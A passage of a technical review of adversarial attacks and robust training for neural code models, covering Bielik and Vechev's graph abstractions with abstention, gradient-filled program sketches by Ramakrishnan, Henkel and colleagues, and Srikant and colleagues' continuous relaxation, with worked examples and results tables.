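This count covers only changes of value, not structural edits. If an attacker inserts another node of type D under node 3, the edge leading up from the new node has feature q7, so the abstraction keeps that edge and the new node can affect the prediction.

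### The ILP doesn't minimise the number of edges

Bielik and Vechev state the goal as minimizing the total number of edges kept across the dataset while the network's loss stays about the same. Their ILP objective instead adds up capacities. A small example, not from the paper, shows that the two objectives can give different results.

Suppose a source sends out 70 and can reach the sink through any of three middle nodes, X, Y or Z. Nodes X and Y have the same type, so the routes through them have the same two edge features, e1 and e2. The route through Z has two other features, e3 and e4. The main options are:

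| Flow | Capacities | Total | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 through Z | e3 = 70, e4 = 70 | 140 | 2 |
| 70 through X | e1 = 70, e2 = 70 | 140 | 4 |
| 35 through X, 35 through Y | e1 = 35, e2 = 35 | 70 | 4 |

The solver chooses the last option because it halves the capacity that e1 and e2 need. This option keeps four edges when two would be enough, and both X and Y can still affect the prediction. With 15,000 possible tokens at each node, X and Y together have 225 million combinations, compared with 15,000 for Z alone. The difference grows with more parallel routes. With seven routes like those through X and Y, the total capacity falls to 20 and the number of edges kept rises to 14.

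Routes like these can't occur in a plain syntax tree, but the extra edges between uses of a variable make them possible. It is unclear how often they occur in real programs.

Capacities also take no account of how common a feature is. A feature on one edge in the whole dataset costs as much as a feature on 10,000 edges if both carry the same maximum flow. To minimise the number of edges, the ILP would need a yes-or-no variable $z_q$ for each feature:

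$$\min \sum_q n_q z_q, \qquad f_{st} \le R\, z_{\phi(s,t)}, \qquad z_q \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $n_q$ is the number of edges in the dataset with feature q, and R is at least as large as the total flow in any graph. This version chooses Z in the example. It is also harder to solve, because choosing connections that each add a fixed amount to the objective is NP-hard in general.

The whole-number requirement has little effect in the published version, because the method only checks which capacities are above zero, and a fractional solution would connect every source to the sink just as well. Dropping the requirement leaves an ordinary linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. This may partly explain why the solver takes less than a second on the ILP.

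The ILP also omits the condition on the loss. It requires connectivity instead, because the network should still be able to use the information if every relevant node has a route to the prediction. But the ILP guarantees only one route and doesn't limit its length. A chain of ten edges with the same feature has an objective value of 70, while a two-edge route with two different features has a value of 140, so the solver, which minimizes this value, would select the chain. A graph network that passes messages for eight steps, like that of Allamanis and colleagues, would carry no information from the far end of the chain to the prediction.

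Attribution is only a local estimate. In the hand-made 3-SAT network of the previous section, suppose exactly one of a clause's three conditions holds. Renaming the variable in that condition would break the clause, but the gradient through the clause is zero (with the usual convention for ReLU at 0), so attribution would miss a node that matters. Bielik and Vechev rely on further training to make up for such errors, which is possible only if the remaining nodes contain enough information.

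### Letting the network abstain

Some types are impossible to predict from the code, and others require evidence from all over the program. If the network had to predict every type, it would need most of the graph. Bielik and Vechev therefore let it abstain, which they consider especially important for obtaining small abstractions.

They add an "abstain" label and replace the usual loss with

$$L = -\log(o \cdot p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}),$$

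where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y, and o is a weight that rewards a correct answer more than an abstention. With o = 1, a network that always abstains has a loss of zero, while a high weight encourages the network to guess.

The effect of the weight is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a label is correct with probability c, and the network divides its probability between that label and abstaining. If it puts p on the label, the expected loss is

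$$-c \log(o\,p + 1 - p) - (1-c)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{c\,o - 1}{o - 1},$$

so the network should put some probability on the label only if c is greater than 1/o. Training starts with o equal to the number of labels, which is nine here. At that weight, any label with a better chance than a random guess is worth some probability. The weight then falls gradually towards 1. At o = 2 the label must be more likely right than wrong, and as o approaches 1 the network has to be almost certain. If the target accuracy is below 100%, the decrease stops shortly before the network would abstain on everything.

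After training, the network answers only when the total probability of the ordinary labels is at least a threshold h, and it then gives the most likely of them. Raising h makes the answers more reliable but less frequent.

### One network, then another

The components come together in a loop:

1. Train a network on unmodified programs, with abstention and a target accuracy slightly below the final one.
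2. Compute the attributions and solve the ILP.
3. Stop if the new abstraction is no smaller than the last one.
4. Otherwise delete the edges it leaves out, continue training the same network adversarially on the reduced graphs, and return to step 2.

At the end, the threshold h is set so that the network reaches the final target accuracy. Edges that the loop deletes never return for that network. Adversarial training between rounds gives the ILP new attributions. A network that has learned to ignore a misleading name should have a smaller gradient at that name, and the next round may then cut it off.

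The resulting network answers some samples reliably and abstains on the others. Bielik and Vechev then write its predicted types into the programs, remove the samples it answered, and train another network on the rest. They repeat this until a new network abstains on every remaining sample. In the example, the first network might predict that `parseInt` returns a number. The next one can use this to infer the type of `v`, because a variable has the same type as the value assigned to it.

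Separate networks can also use separate abstractions. The arguments of `parseInt` are irrelevant to the type of the call, but a network that predicts the type of the second argument needs that argument as input. A single abstraction for both predictions would keep edges that one of them doesn't need.

The sequence is vulnerable because later networks depend on earlier ones. If a transformation made the first network wrong about `parseInt`, the next network's input would include that error. An abstention could also cause trouble, because the next network would be missing a type it had learned to use. It is therefore important that the early networks be nearly perfect. If every sample needs an answer, a final network without abstention covers the remaining ones.

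### The random search inside the loop

Adversarial training still needs a way to maximise the loss on the reduced graphs. Bielik and Vechev call their method greedy search, but it samples edits at random rather than building up an attack step by step. For each sample, it draws a number t from a normal distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.4, then edits each position in the program with probability t. If several edits are possible at a position, it picks one at random. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, t would be negative about 40% of the time, and those draws would leave the program unchanged unless the code handles them separately.

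Training tries only 20 variants per sample, compared with 1,300 in the evaluation. If several of the 20 lead to a wrong answer, the network trains on all of them, whereas the min-max formula would use only the one with the highest loss. Each pass uses new variants, so the network sees up to two orders of magnitude more data than the original dataset contains.

The smaller graph helps this sampler in a limited way. Suppose a particular pair of new names at two connected nodes fools the network, and each node has v possible names. The sampler finds the pair with probability (t/v)², however many other positions the program has, so cutting off other nodes does not make the pair easier to find. It only removes the damaging combinations that involve those nodes. A maximiser with a fixed number of edits would benefit more, because it could use all of them on nodes connected to the prediction. If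 it had one edit and chose uniformly among 100 positions, five of them connected to the prediction, it would waste 95% of its attempts without the smaller graph.

Bielik and Vechev point out that for some predictions the reduced graph is small enough for a computer to try every valid renaming. This gives an exact answer for renamings, which random sampling never does. In 2020, they considered proofs for larger cases, for example with interval bounds, an open problem.

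### Measured robustness

The main experiments use a gated graph neural network (GGNN), as Allamanis and colleagues did. With standard training, its robustness is 52.1%. Adversarial training alone raises this to 57.9%, and the full method reaches 67.0%.

Bielik and Vechev publish results for several other networks with their code. The figures in the table are percentages. Those for standard and adversarial training are medians of three runs, while the full method's figures come from the log of a single run:

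| Network and training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention, standard | 88.17 | 44.95 |
| LSTM with attention, adversarial | 87.50 | 51.93 |
| DeepTyper, standard | 88.38 | 52.42 |
| DeepTyper, adversarial | 87.08 | 55.15 |
| Graph convolutional network, standard | 82.56 | 49.11 |
| Graph convolutional network, adversarial | 81.90 | 49.34 |
| Graph transformer, standard | 89.28 | 47.41 |
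| Graph transformer, adversarial | 88.31 | 50.02 |
| GGNN, standard | 86.64 | 52.05 |
| GGNN, adversarial | 86.07 | 57.86 |
| GGNN, full method | 87.71 | 66.95 |

The full method was tested on 25,120 samples, according to its log. The percentages for the simpler GGNNs also correspond to whole numbers of samples out of 25,120, so the methods seem to have been compared on the same test set. Of these samples, 13,075 are robust after standard training, 14,535 after adversarial training and 16,819 with the full method.

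The final network in the sequence has to answer every remaining sample, so abstention does not inflate the last number. Of the 8,301 samples that aren't robust, the networks get 3,087 wrong before any modification. They get the other 5,214 right at first, but for each of these at least one tested modification makes the answer wrong. Random edits therefore still easily break nearly a quarter of the correct predictions.

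Adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The full method is 1.6 points more accurate than the adversarially trained GGNN, and more accurate than the GGNN with standard training. This is unusual, since making a model more robust often makes it less accurate. The higher accuracy may come from the sequence of networks, because later networks can use types that earlier ones predicted.

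Networks that may abstain can be almost perfect on the samples they answer, but they abstain on about 70% of all samples. In an earlier version of the paper, five networks in sequence with a target accuracy of 100% reached 99.99% accuracy and robustness while abstaining on 75.9% of the samples. The only errors were two test samples with code structures that were not in the training data. With a target of 99%, twelve networks had a robustness of 99.6% and abstained on 61.25% of the samples, whereas a single network would have abstained on 82%.

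### How much of the gain comes from the ILP

The improvement from 57.9% to 67.0% is the combined effect of the abstraction, abstention and the sequence of networks. No table isolates the contribution of the ILP. The closest evidence is a test in the earlier version of the paper, which used a graph transformer and a target accuracy of 100%:

| Components | Correct answers on the original programs | Share of these still correct under every tested variant |
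|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 2.51% | 14.44% |
| Abstention and adversarial training | 2.03% | 28.94% |
| Full method | 24.10% | 95.86% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the proportion of all samples that the network got right every time. It is 0.4% with abstention alone, 0.6% with adversarial training added, and 23.1% with the full method. The robustness score does not reflect this difference, because it counts abstentions as successes and is above 99% in all three cases.

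The jump is so large that the abstraction is probably important. But the full method also trains several networks in sequence, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't compare the ILP with a simpler way of deleting edges, such as dropping the features with the lowest average attribution, so we can't tell whether the ILP itself matters or whether any reasonable way of thinning the graph would work as well.

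The two versions of the paper also report very different robustness scores. In the earlier version, an LSTM scores 4.2% and the full method 83.8%. In the later one, the scores are about 45% and 67%. The number of variants per sample rose from 230 to 1,300, but testing more variants cannot raise a given network's score. The LSTM's improvement must therefore have another cause, such as a different set of transformations or changes to the network.

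One argument for the method is that a graph network's prediction depends on fewer positions, which is how Bielik and Vechev originally explained the large gap between the LSTM and the graph transformer. But in the later results, DeepTyper, a recurrent network from previous work on type inference, is as robust as the GGNN under standard training, so reading a graph is evidently not enough by itself to make a model more robust.

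More training data does not replace the method either. In the earlier version, training on ten times as many programs raised the adversarially trained graph transformer's accuracy by about 3 points, to 93.4%, and its robustness by about 2.5 points, to 56.9%.

### What it costs

Solving the ILP is a minor expense. The code does require Gurobi, a commercial solver that is available under an academic licence.

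Editing the programs takes longer, and how long depends on the type of edit. Renaming a variable or replacing a constant leaves the structure of the graph unchanged, so the implementation can edit the network's input arrays directly. Doing this once for the whole training set takes 0.1 seconds. For a structural edit, it has to turn the arrays back into programs, edit those, and convert them again, which takes 7 seconds. Twenty variants per sample would take 2 seconds per pass if all the edits were renamings, and 140 seconds if they were all structural.

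By comparison, an ordinary training pass for the LSTM takes less than 5 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX, a graphics card from 2018, and the whole training takes about two minutes. Testing its robustness takes about 15 minutes. A sequence of eight GGNNs takes several hours to train. Each network needs the predictions of those before it, so they can't be trained in parallel on more graphics cards.

### Where the method applies

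Bielik and Vechev's method works only on networks whose dependencies follow the edges of a graph. It doesn't support BiLSTMs, because they have no edges to delete.

They tested it only on type inference, which is a favourable case. The type of an expression often depends on a few nearby nodes, so most of the graph can be removed. A method's name may depend on its entire body, so an abstraction for code summarisation would probably have to keep much more of the graph, leaving the maximiser with a larger search.

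Another option is to design a sparse graph by hand. *LambdaNet* also predicts types in TypeScript, but it first uses a light analysis of the source code to build a type dependency graph, which links the unknown types through logical constraints and information about names and usage. Bielik and Vechev expect such a network to be quite robust, because the analysis has already left out much of the program. But someone has to know in advance what matters for the task, whereas the ILP derives this from a trained network.

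Bielik and Vechev also mention a follow-up by Abstreiter, Bielik and Vechev (2020) that learns sparse graphs end to end, without an external solver. A later thesis by Pashakhanloo uses walks through large program graphs to leave out unrelated context. *SparseCoder*, by Yang, Jakubowski and colleagues, applies a similar idea to networks that read code as a sequence. It combines sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the others, with learned rules for dropping tokens.

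Dropping tokens may not make a network more robust if an edit elsewhere in the program can change which tokens are dropped, because the prediction then still depends on the edited part. Bielik and Vechev avoid this for renamings by using only node and edge types to decide what to drop. A method that scores each token in the context of the whole program would lose that protection.

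## Program sketches filled in by gradients

Bielik and Vechev reduce the part of a program that can affect a prediction, but they still search for damaging edits at random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the network's gradient for part of the search. A gradient can guide the choice of tokens but not the insertion of code, so their method first applies the transformations, leaving holes where names and strings belong, and then uses the gradient to fill them.

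They call the incomplete program a program sketch. Renaming `b` in `foo` and adding a print statement at the end gives this one:

```
def foo():
    ◦1 = 0
    r = ◦1 + 5
    print("◦2")
```

The hole `◦1` occurs twice because the program uses the variable twice. Both occurrences always receive the same name, so the search can't rename only one of them. With a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens and a different token in each hole, this sketch can be filled in about 225 million ways.

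### Sketches without a specification

The term "sketch" comes from program synthesis, in which a computer writes part of a program. In a system that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues described in 2006, a programmer supplies a program with holes and a separate specification of what the finished program should do. The computer must fill the holes so that the program meets the specification.

Suppose the specification is `x + x` and the sketch is `x * ??`. The synthesiser might try 3 first. A verifier rejects this value and returns a counterexample such as x = 1, where the sketch gives 3 and the specification gives 2. The synthesiser adds the counterexample to its tests and proposes only values that pass them, which leaves 2. The verifier accepts 2 and the search ends.

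An attack on a code model needs no verifier, because filling the sketch's holes with any distinct, unused names leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The hard part is finding the filling with the highest loss. A synthesiser can stop as soon as the verifier accepts a value, but an attacker who has found a damaging filling can't easily tell whether a more damaging one exists.

Some of the transformations preserve behaviour only loosely. Henkel's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts*, has a chapter on the same approach and illustrates all eight transformations with a short Java method. The field renaming changes `this.log` inside that method but not elsewhere in the class, so the method would no longer match the rest of the class. The try-catch example has an empty catch block, so the method would swallow exceptions, although the accompanying text says the block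 passes them on. These flaws hardly matter for code summarisation, because the network takes one method at a time as input and the method's correct name stays the same. The edits are therefore still label-preserving in Bielik and Vechev's sense.

### The steps of the search

The search takes a program, its correct label, the current network and a budget of k transformations. It then does the following:

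1. List every sequence of k transformations.
2. Apply each sequence to the program, which gives one sketch per sequence.
3. Run the network on each sketch, compute the gradient of the loss at the holes, and use it to choose a token for each hole.
4. Run the network on each completed program and return the program with the highest loss.

The search therefore tries every sequence of transformation types but only approximates the worst choice of tokens. It doesn't optimize the sites, which the transformation tool picks at random.

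Ramakrishnan and colleagues published a revised version at a software engineering conference in 2022, with Henkel as first author. Henkel's thesis, from the same year, describes a search that picks a sequence at random instead of enumerating them all. It uses the term "resolver" for a procedure that fills holes, and omits the proof that the search is PSPACE-hard. The scores under attack are the same as in 2020, but the revised version adds experiments on code from other sources and in other programming languages.

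### How the gradient chooses a token

Each hole starts with a placeholder so the network can process the sketch. The loss has a gradient with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector at the hole, including the entries for tokens other than the placeholder. The gradient's entry for `world` estimates how quickly the loss would rise if the input moved towards `world`.

A hole that stands for a variable may occur at several positions, and one token has to suit them all. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the occurrences:

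$$G_{h,j} = \frac{1}{|P_h|}\sum_{p \in P_h} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{p,j}}$$

Here $P_h$ is the set of positions where hole h occurs, and $x_{p,j}$ is the entry for token j in the one-hot vector at position p. The token with the largest average fills the hole. For example, if `world` has gradient entries of 0.6 and −0.2 at the two positions of `◦1`, its average is 0.2. A token with 0.3 at both positions would fill the hole instead, even though `world` has the highest single entry.

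Henkel describes the same choice as taking a step of gradient ascent on the one-hot vector, then choosing the token with the largest entry. The step size doesn't matter as long as the search ignores the placeholder, because all the other entries start at zero and a larger step multiplies them by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

The step is cheap because the one-hot vector reaches the network only through the embedding matrix. By the chain rule,

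$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{p,j}} = E_j \cdot g_p,$$

where $E_j$ is the embedding of token j and $g_p$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position p. One forward and one backward pass give $g_p$, and one matrix multiplication then scores all 15,000 tokens.

The same token may score highest for two holes that must be filled with different tokens. Suppose `world` scores 0.9 for one hole and 0.8 for the other, while the next-best token, `set`, scores 0.2 and 0.7. Putting `world` in the first hole and `set` in the second gives a total of 1.6, while the reverse gives 1.0. An algorithm that fills holes in a fixed order could end up with the worse arrangement.

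### HotFlip and DAMP

Ramakrishnan and colleagues took the gradient step from two earlier attacks. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, attacks text classifiers by replacing characters or words. It estimates the effect of replacing token a with token b as the difference between two gradient entries:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

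The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, because the replacement changes one entry of the one-hot vector from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. In a sketch, the replaced token a is always the placeholder, so the second term is the same for every candidate. Ranking tokens by the first term alone therefore gives the same order as HotFlip.

The other attack is DAMP, short for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2020) uses it to rename variables and add unused ones. DAMP holds the network's weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the program's names. An attacker can aim for any wrong answer by raising the loss on the correct label, or for a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss on that label.

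DAMP also checks its estimates. According to Henkel, it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, runs the network with each one, and repeats the process a few times. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take only the top token and stop after one step. Yefet and colleagues report that attacks on code2vec and two types of graph network succeed up to 94% of the time when any wrong answer counts, and up to 89% when the goal is a specific wrong answer.

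Yefet and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no retraining. It measures how far each variable's name is from the rest of the code in embedding space, and replaces the most distant name with an "unknown" token if the distance exceeds a threshold. This would catch a name that is plainly out of place, but an attacker could look for a damaging name that fits the surrounding code.

### When the estimate picks the wrong token

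A small example shows how the gradient can mislead the search. Suppose each token's embedding has two coordinates, e1 and e2, and the loss near a hole is

$$L = e_1 + 0.5\,e_2 - 0.4\,e_1^2.$$

The placeholder is at (0,0), where the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0.5). The squared term does not affect the gradient at this point, so the linear estimate ignores it. There are three candidate tokens:

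| Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (0,2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (3,0) | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The search picks the token at (3,0), which improves the network's answer, although the token at (0,2) would have been the most damaging. The estimate is wrong because it is a product of two vectors and so favours long embeddings. These are far from the placeholder, where the linear approximation is least reliable.

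A second gradient step helps only if the search records its results. At (3,0) the gradient is (−1.4, 0.5), so the three tokens score −1.4, 1.0 and −4.2, and the search moves to (0,2). But the gradient at (0,2) is again (1, 0.5), so a third step would return to (3,0). A search that ran the network on every token it visited and kept the best one would end with (0,2). With a shortlist of three, DAMP would find that token in its first round.

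The single-step search runs the network on the completed program only to compare it with programs from other sequences. It produces one filling for each sketch, so it cannot replace a poor one with another.

Sketches with several holes add another source of error, because the search computes every hole's gradient while all the holes still contain placeholders. Suppose a sketch has two holes and the loss is the product of two numbers, u from the first hole and v from the second, both 0 for the placeholders. Both gradients are then zero, so the search can't use them to find tokens with u = 1 and v = 1, which would raise the loss by 1.

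### Gradient filling compared with random filling

Despite these failures, tokens chosen with the gradient do more damage than tokens chosen at random. Henkel applied each transformation separately to normally trained networks and measured how many F1 points they lost. The test programs came from java-small, a Java dataset from the code2seq work. One of the networks, seq2seq, is recurrent and reads the code as subtokens.

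| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
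| Unroll while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Giving parameters and local variables random names does almost no harm, so nearly all the damage from these renamings comes from the choice of token. Inserted code does some harm whatever it contains, and choosing its tokens by gradient roughly doubles or triples the effect in most cases. Henkel calls gradient filling strictly better than random filling except for loop unrolling, which leaves no hole to fill. But for code2seq, the two also tie on field renaming.

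The difference between transformations is probably due in part to how often each one applies. A print statement or a try-catch block can be added to any method, while unrolling needs a while loop and boolean replacement needs `true` or `false`.

The random and gradient resolvers also differ in how they build new names. The random resolver joins a random number of subtokens, whereas the gradient resolver chooses a single token. Their names therefore differ in length, and the table can't separate the effect of length from the benefit of the gradient.

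### Shortcuts for training

The full search is too slow to run on every program in every training step, partly because each new sketch must be converted back and forth between two formats. The transformation tool works on syntax trees, but the network takes subtokens or paths as input. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use several shortcuts to keep this work out of the training loop.

Setting k = 1 during training saves the most work. Each program then has at most eight sketches, compared with 32,768 when k = 5. The transformation tool generates all the sketches before training begins. The code repository, *Semantic Robustness of Models on Source Code*, stores each training example and its transformed variants in one record.

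Because the sketches are prepared in advance, the randomly chosen sites stay the same throughout training. If the tool chose `b` when it made the renaming sketch for `foo`, training will try many names for `b` but will never rename `r`. Training still covers a wide range of sites across the 150,000 programs, but the search for each program covers very few of them.

Training refills the holes only once every one or two epochs (passes over the training data). Between refills, the network's weights change, but the tokens are still the ones chosen using an older network's gradient. Adversarial training is meant to remove the weaknesses it finds, so a token may lose much of its effect before the next refill.

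The search also selects one transformation for a whole batch of programs. Suppose that in a batch of two programs, renaming gives losses of 3 and 1, and a print statement gives losses of 1 and 2.5. The best single choice is renaming, with an average loss of 2, but choosing separately for each program would give an average of 2.75. This gap is likely to grow as batches get larger and more varied.

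Finally, the training loss includes the original programs with a weight of 0.4:

$$0.4\,L(w, x, y) + 0.6\,L(w, x', y)$$

Here $x'$ is the transformed program. The min-max formula would put all the weight on $x'$. Keeping some weight on unmodified programs protects the accuracy that most users care about, but then training no longer minimises the worst-case loss alone, even with a perfect maximiser.

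Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method needs less computation than Bielik and Vechev's mainly because it trains one network instead of a sequence of them. Henkel lists the absence of a computationally demanding ILP as an advantage, but Bielik and Vechev's solver takes less than a second. Henkel and Bielik both suggest combining the two approaches.

### Results against a single transformation

The main experiments use four datasets: java-small, py150 (a Python dataset), and csn/java and csn/python, which come from the CodeSearchNet collection. Ramakrishnan and colleagues randomly reduced each dataset from about half a million methods to 150,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing.

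They compare four kinds of training. Normal training uses only the original programs. Augmentation adds randomly transformed copies, made in advance without consulting the network. The other two are adversarial, one with random filling and one with gradient filling. The table gives F1 after an attack that makes one transformation and fills the holes by gradient:

| Network and training | csn/java | java-small | csn/python | py150 |
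|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, normal | 17.2 | 23.3 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| seq2seq, augmentation | 21.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| seq2seq, random filling | 30.1 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| seq2seq, gradient filling | 32.8 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, normal | 19.6 | 24.6 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| code2seq, augmentation | 19.7 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| code2seq, random filling | 23.5 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| code2seq, gradient filling | 27.5 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 29.5 |

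Gradient filling gives the best result in every column, but how much the gradient itself contributes varies considerably. On csn/java, adversarial training with gradient filling raises seq2seq's score by 15.6 points, and random filling alone raises it by 12.9, or 83% as much. This share is similar on csn/python, somewhat lower on py150, and about half on java-small (4.2 of 8.7 points). For code2seq, random filling provides between 49% and 57% of the gain on every dataset.

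The gap between augmentation and random filling is harder to explain, because neither uses the gradient to choose tokens. On csn/java, the gap is 8.7 points for seq2seq, more than three times the further gain from gradient filling. This is probably because adversarial training can choose transformations based on the current network, while augmentation uses copies made in advance. The two methods also weight the original programs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

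Random filling did not always beat augmentation. For seq2seq on java-small, random filling scored 27.5 and augmentation scored 27.8. This contradicts the 2022 abstract, in which Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation. Gradient filling did beat augmentation in all eight comparisons.

Before adversarial training, code2seq withstands the attack better than seq2seq on all four datasets. After training with gradient filling, seq2seq does better on all four, by 0.4 to 8.4 points. Henkel had expected code2seq to do better on every task, because its creators designed it specifically for code, and offers no firm explanation for the reversal. One possibility, which the experiments don't test, is that renaming a variable changes every path that ends at it, and so disturbs much of code2seq's input.

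These are small networks from 2020, and their scores are weak evidence of how a current language model would respond to the same edits. Henkel named large transformer models as the obvious next case in 2022. The comparisons between training methods may carry over better than the scores, but only new experiments could confirm this.

Another concern is that training and testing use the same kind of search. A network could learn to give misleading gradients at the placeholders while staying vulnerable to other tokens, and it would then look more robust than it is. Henkel finds some evidence against this. Gradient filling still damages the adversarially trained networks more than random filling does, so the gradient still points towards harmful tokens. A stronger test would attack these networks with a search that doesn't depend on this gradient step.

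### Unmodified code from other sources

Adversarial training might make a network resistant to strange names at the cost of its performance on ordinary code. One way to check is to test it on unmodified programs from a dataset that it wasn't trained on. Henkel did this in both directions between the two Java datasets and between the two Python datasets:

| Training data → test data | seq2seq, normal | seq2seq, robust | code2seq, normal | code2seq, robust |
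|---|---|---|---|---|
| java-small → csn/java | 29.4 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| csn/java → java-small | 34.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| py150 → csn/python | 20.0 | 31.9 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| csn/python → py150 | 25.2 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 |

The robust networks score higher in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth the difference is only 0.1 points. Projects name things differently, so a network that relies less on particular names should cope better with unfamiliar code. Seq2seq's 12-point gain from py150 to csn/python is much larger than the others, and one pair of datasets isn't enough to tell whether it is typical.

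Henkel also tested seq2seq on a programming language it had not seen in training. Robust training gained an average of about 4 points for networks trained on Python and tested on Java, but lost about 3 for those trained on Java and tested on Python. The second effect depends on the training data, although Henkel describes it as clearly negative. On the two Python datasets, the network trained on java-small gained 2.9 and 0.8 points, while the one trained on csn/java lost 5.8 and 9.3. With only two trained networks of each kind for each direction, the results can't establish that the direction itself matters.

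### Results against five transformations

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested networks trained on single transformations against sequences of five transformations. Averaged over the four datasets, the strongest attack lowers seq2seq's F1 by 21.3 points after normal training and by 9.4 after adversarial training. Code2seq's F1 falls by 24.1 and 16.7 points, respectively.

Henkel writes that the robust networks retain 56% and 31% more of their original performance, but the percentages measure how much smaller their losses are. For example, 9.4 is 56% less than 21.3. If both seq2seq networks scored 35 before the attack, the normal one would score 13.7 after it and the robust one 25.6, so the robust one would retain 87% more.

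Training on single edits therefore gives substantial protection against longer sequences, at least when the attacker uses the same eight transformations. This is useful in practice because training against sequences of five edits would take a great deal of computation. A full search would try 32,768 sequences on each of 150,000 programs, or 4.9 billion sketches per pass over the data.

One such pass would take almost nine years at the speed Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for code2seq on the test set. For each sketch, applying the transformations takes about 3 milliseconds, filling the holes takes 36 and evaluating the result takes 18.

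Gradient filling is the slowest of the three steps, but it is far quicker than trying every token. Evaluating 15,000 tokens for a single hole at 18 milliseconds each would take four and a half minutes, while the gradient step takes 36 milliseconds. Even with k = 1, refilling eight sketches for each training program would take about 12 hours at the speed measured on the test set, which is why training doesn't refill them for every batch.

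The five-step scores overstate robustness because they are based on only ten attack sequences per program, 0.03% of the total. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled 50 sequences instead of 10, they found more damaging programs, and the same network's F1 fell from 29.7 to 27.4.

It is unclear how much too optimistic the score is. Four more fivefold increases would bring the sample to about 31,000, close to the full set. If each lowered F1 by another 2.3 points, the score would fall to about 18. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the decline would continue at that rate. It may well slow down, because many sequences produce similar or identical programs.

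Even the full set of sequences would not always include the worst program, because the search would still take one filling per sketch from a linear estimate and the transformation tool would still choose the sites at random. In a method with ten local variables, a single renaming has a one-in-ten chance of picking the variable whose name matters most. Srikant and colleagues avoid this random choice by optimising the sites and tokens together.

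## Choosing where and what to change by continuous relaxation

Srikant and colleagues object that the sketch method looks for a damaging token but leaves the site to chance. Their own search treats both choices as unknowns in one optimisation problem. They illustrate the difference with a Python method whose name a network correctly predicts as `call`:

```
def __call__(self, *a, **ka):
    for key, value in dict(*a, **ka).items():
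        setattr(self, key, value)
    return self
```

If the search picks a site at random, the gradient step renames `key` to `save` and the prediction stays the same. A search that also chooses the site renames the parameter `a` to `copies`, which doesn't change the prediction either. If the search also smooths the loss by averaging it over nearby points, it renames `a` to `datetime`, and the network's prediction changes to `create`.

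### Sites and tokens as vectors

The formulation has two unknowns for each position i in the program. The number $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes the position and 0 if it doesn't, and the one-hot vector $u_i$ gives the new token. If $P_i$ is the one-hot vector of the original token, the transformed program is

$$P'_i = (1 - z_i)\,P_i + z_i\,u_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k.$$

The maximiser looks for the z and u with the highest loss. In `foo`, renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end corresponds to this choice of z:

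| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `def` | gap | `b` | `=` | `0` | gap | `r` | `=` | `b` | `+` | `5` | gap |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors $u_3$ and $u_9$ have their 1 in the tenth place, for `world`, and $u_{12}$ has its 1 in the eighth, for `set`. At position 3 the formula gives 0 · `b` + 1 · `world`, which is `world`. At position 7 it gives `r` regardless of $u_7$, because $z_7$ is 0.

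The entries of z add up to 3 here, although the attack uses only two sites, because `b` occurs twice. Taken literally, the constraint would make it impossible to rename `b` with a budget of k = 1. Srikant and colleagues define k as a number of sites, so the sum should have one term per site, with a single number controlling both occurrences of `b`. The constraints in the paper also don't require $u_3$ and $u_9$ to be equal, or stop `b` and `r` from both becoming `world`, so an implementation has to enforce these rules separately.

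### Fractions instead of yes or no

The continuous relaxation of this combinatorial problem lets each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, and lets each $u_i$ be any list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With 15,000 tokens, the five sites of `foo` need 5 numbers for $z$ and 75,000 for $u$, and gradient ascent can adjust all of them at once.

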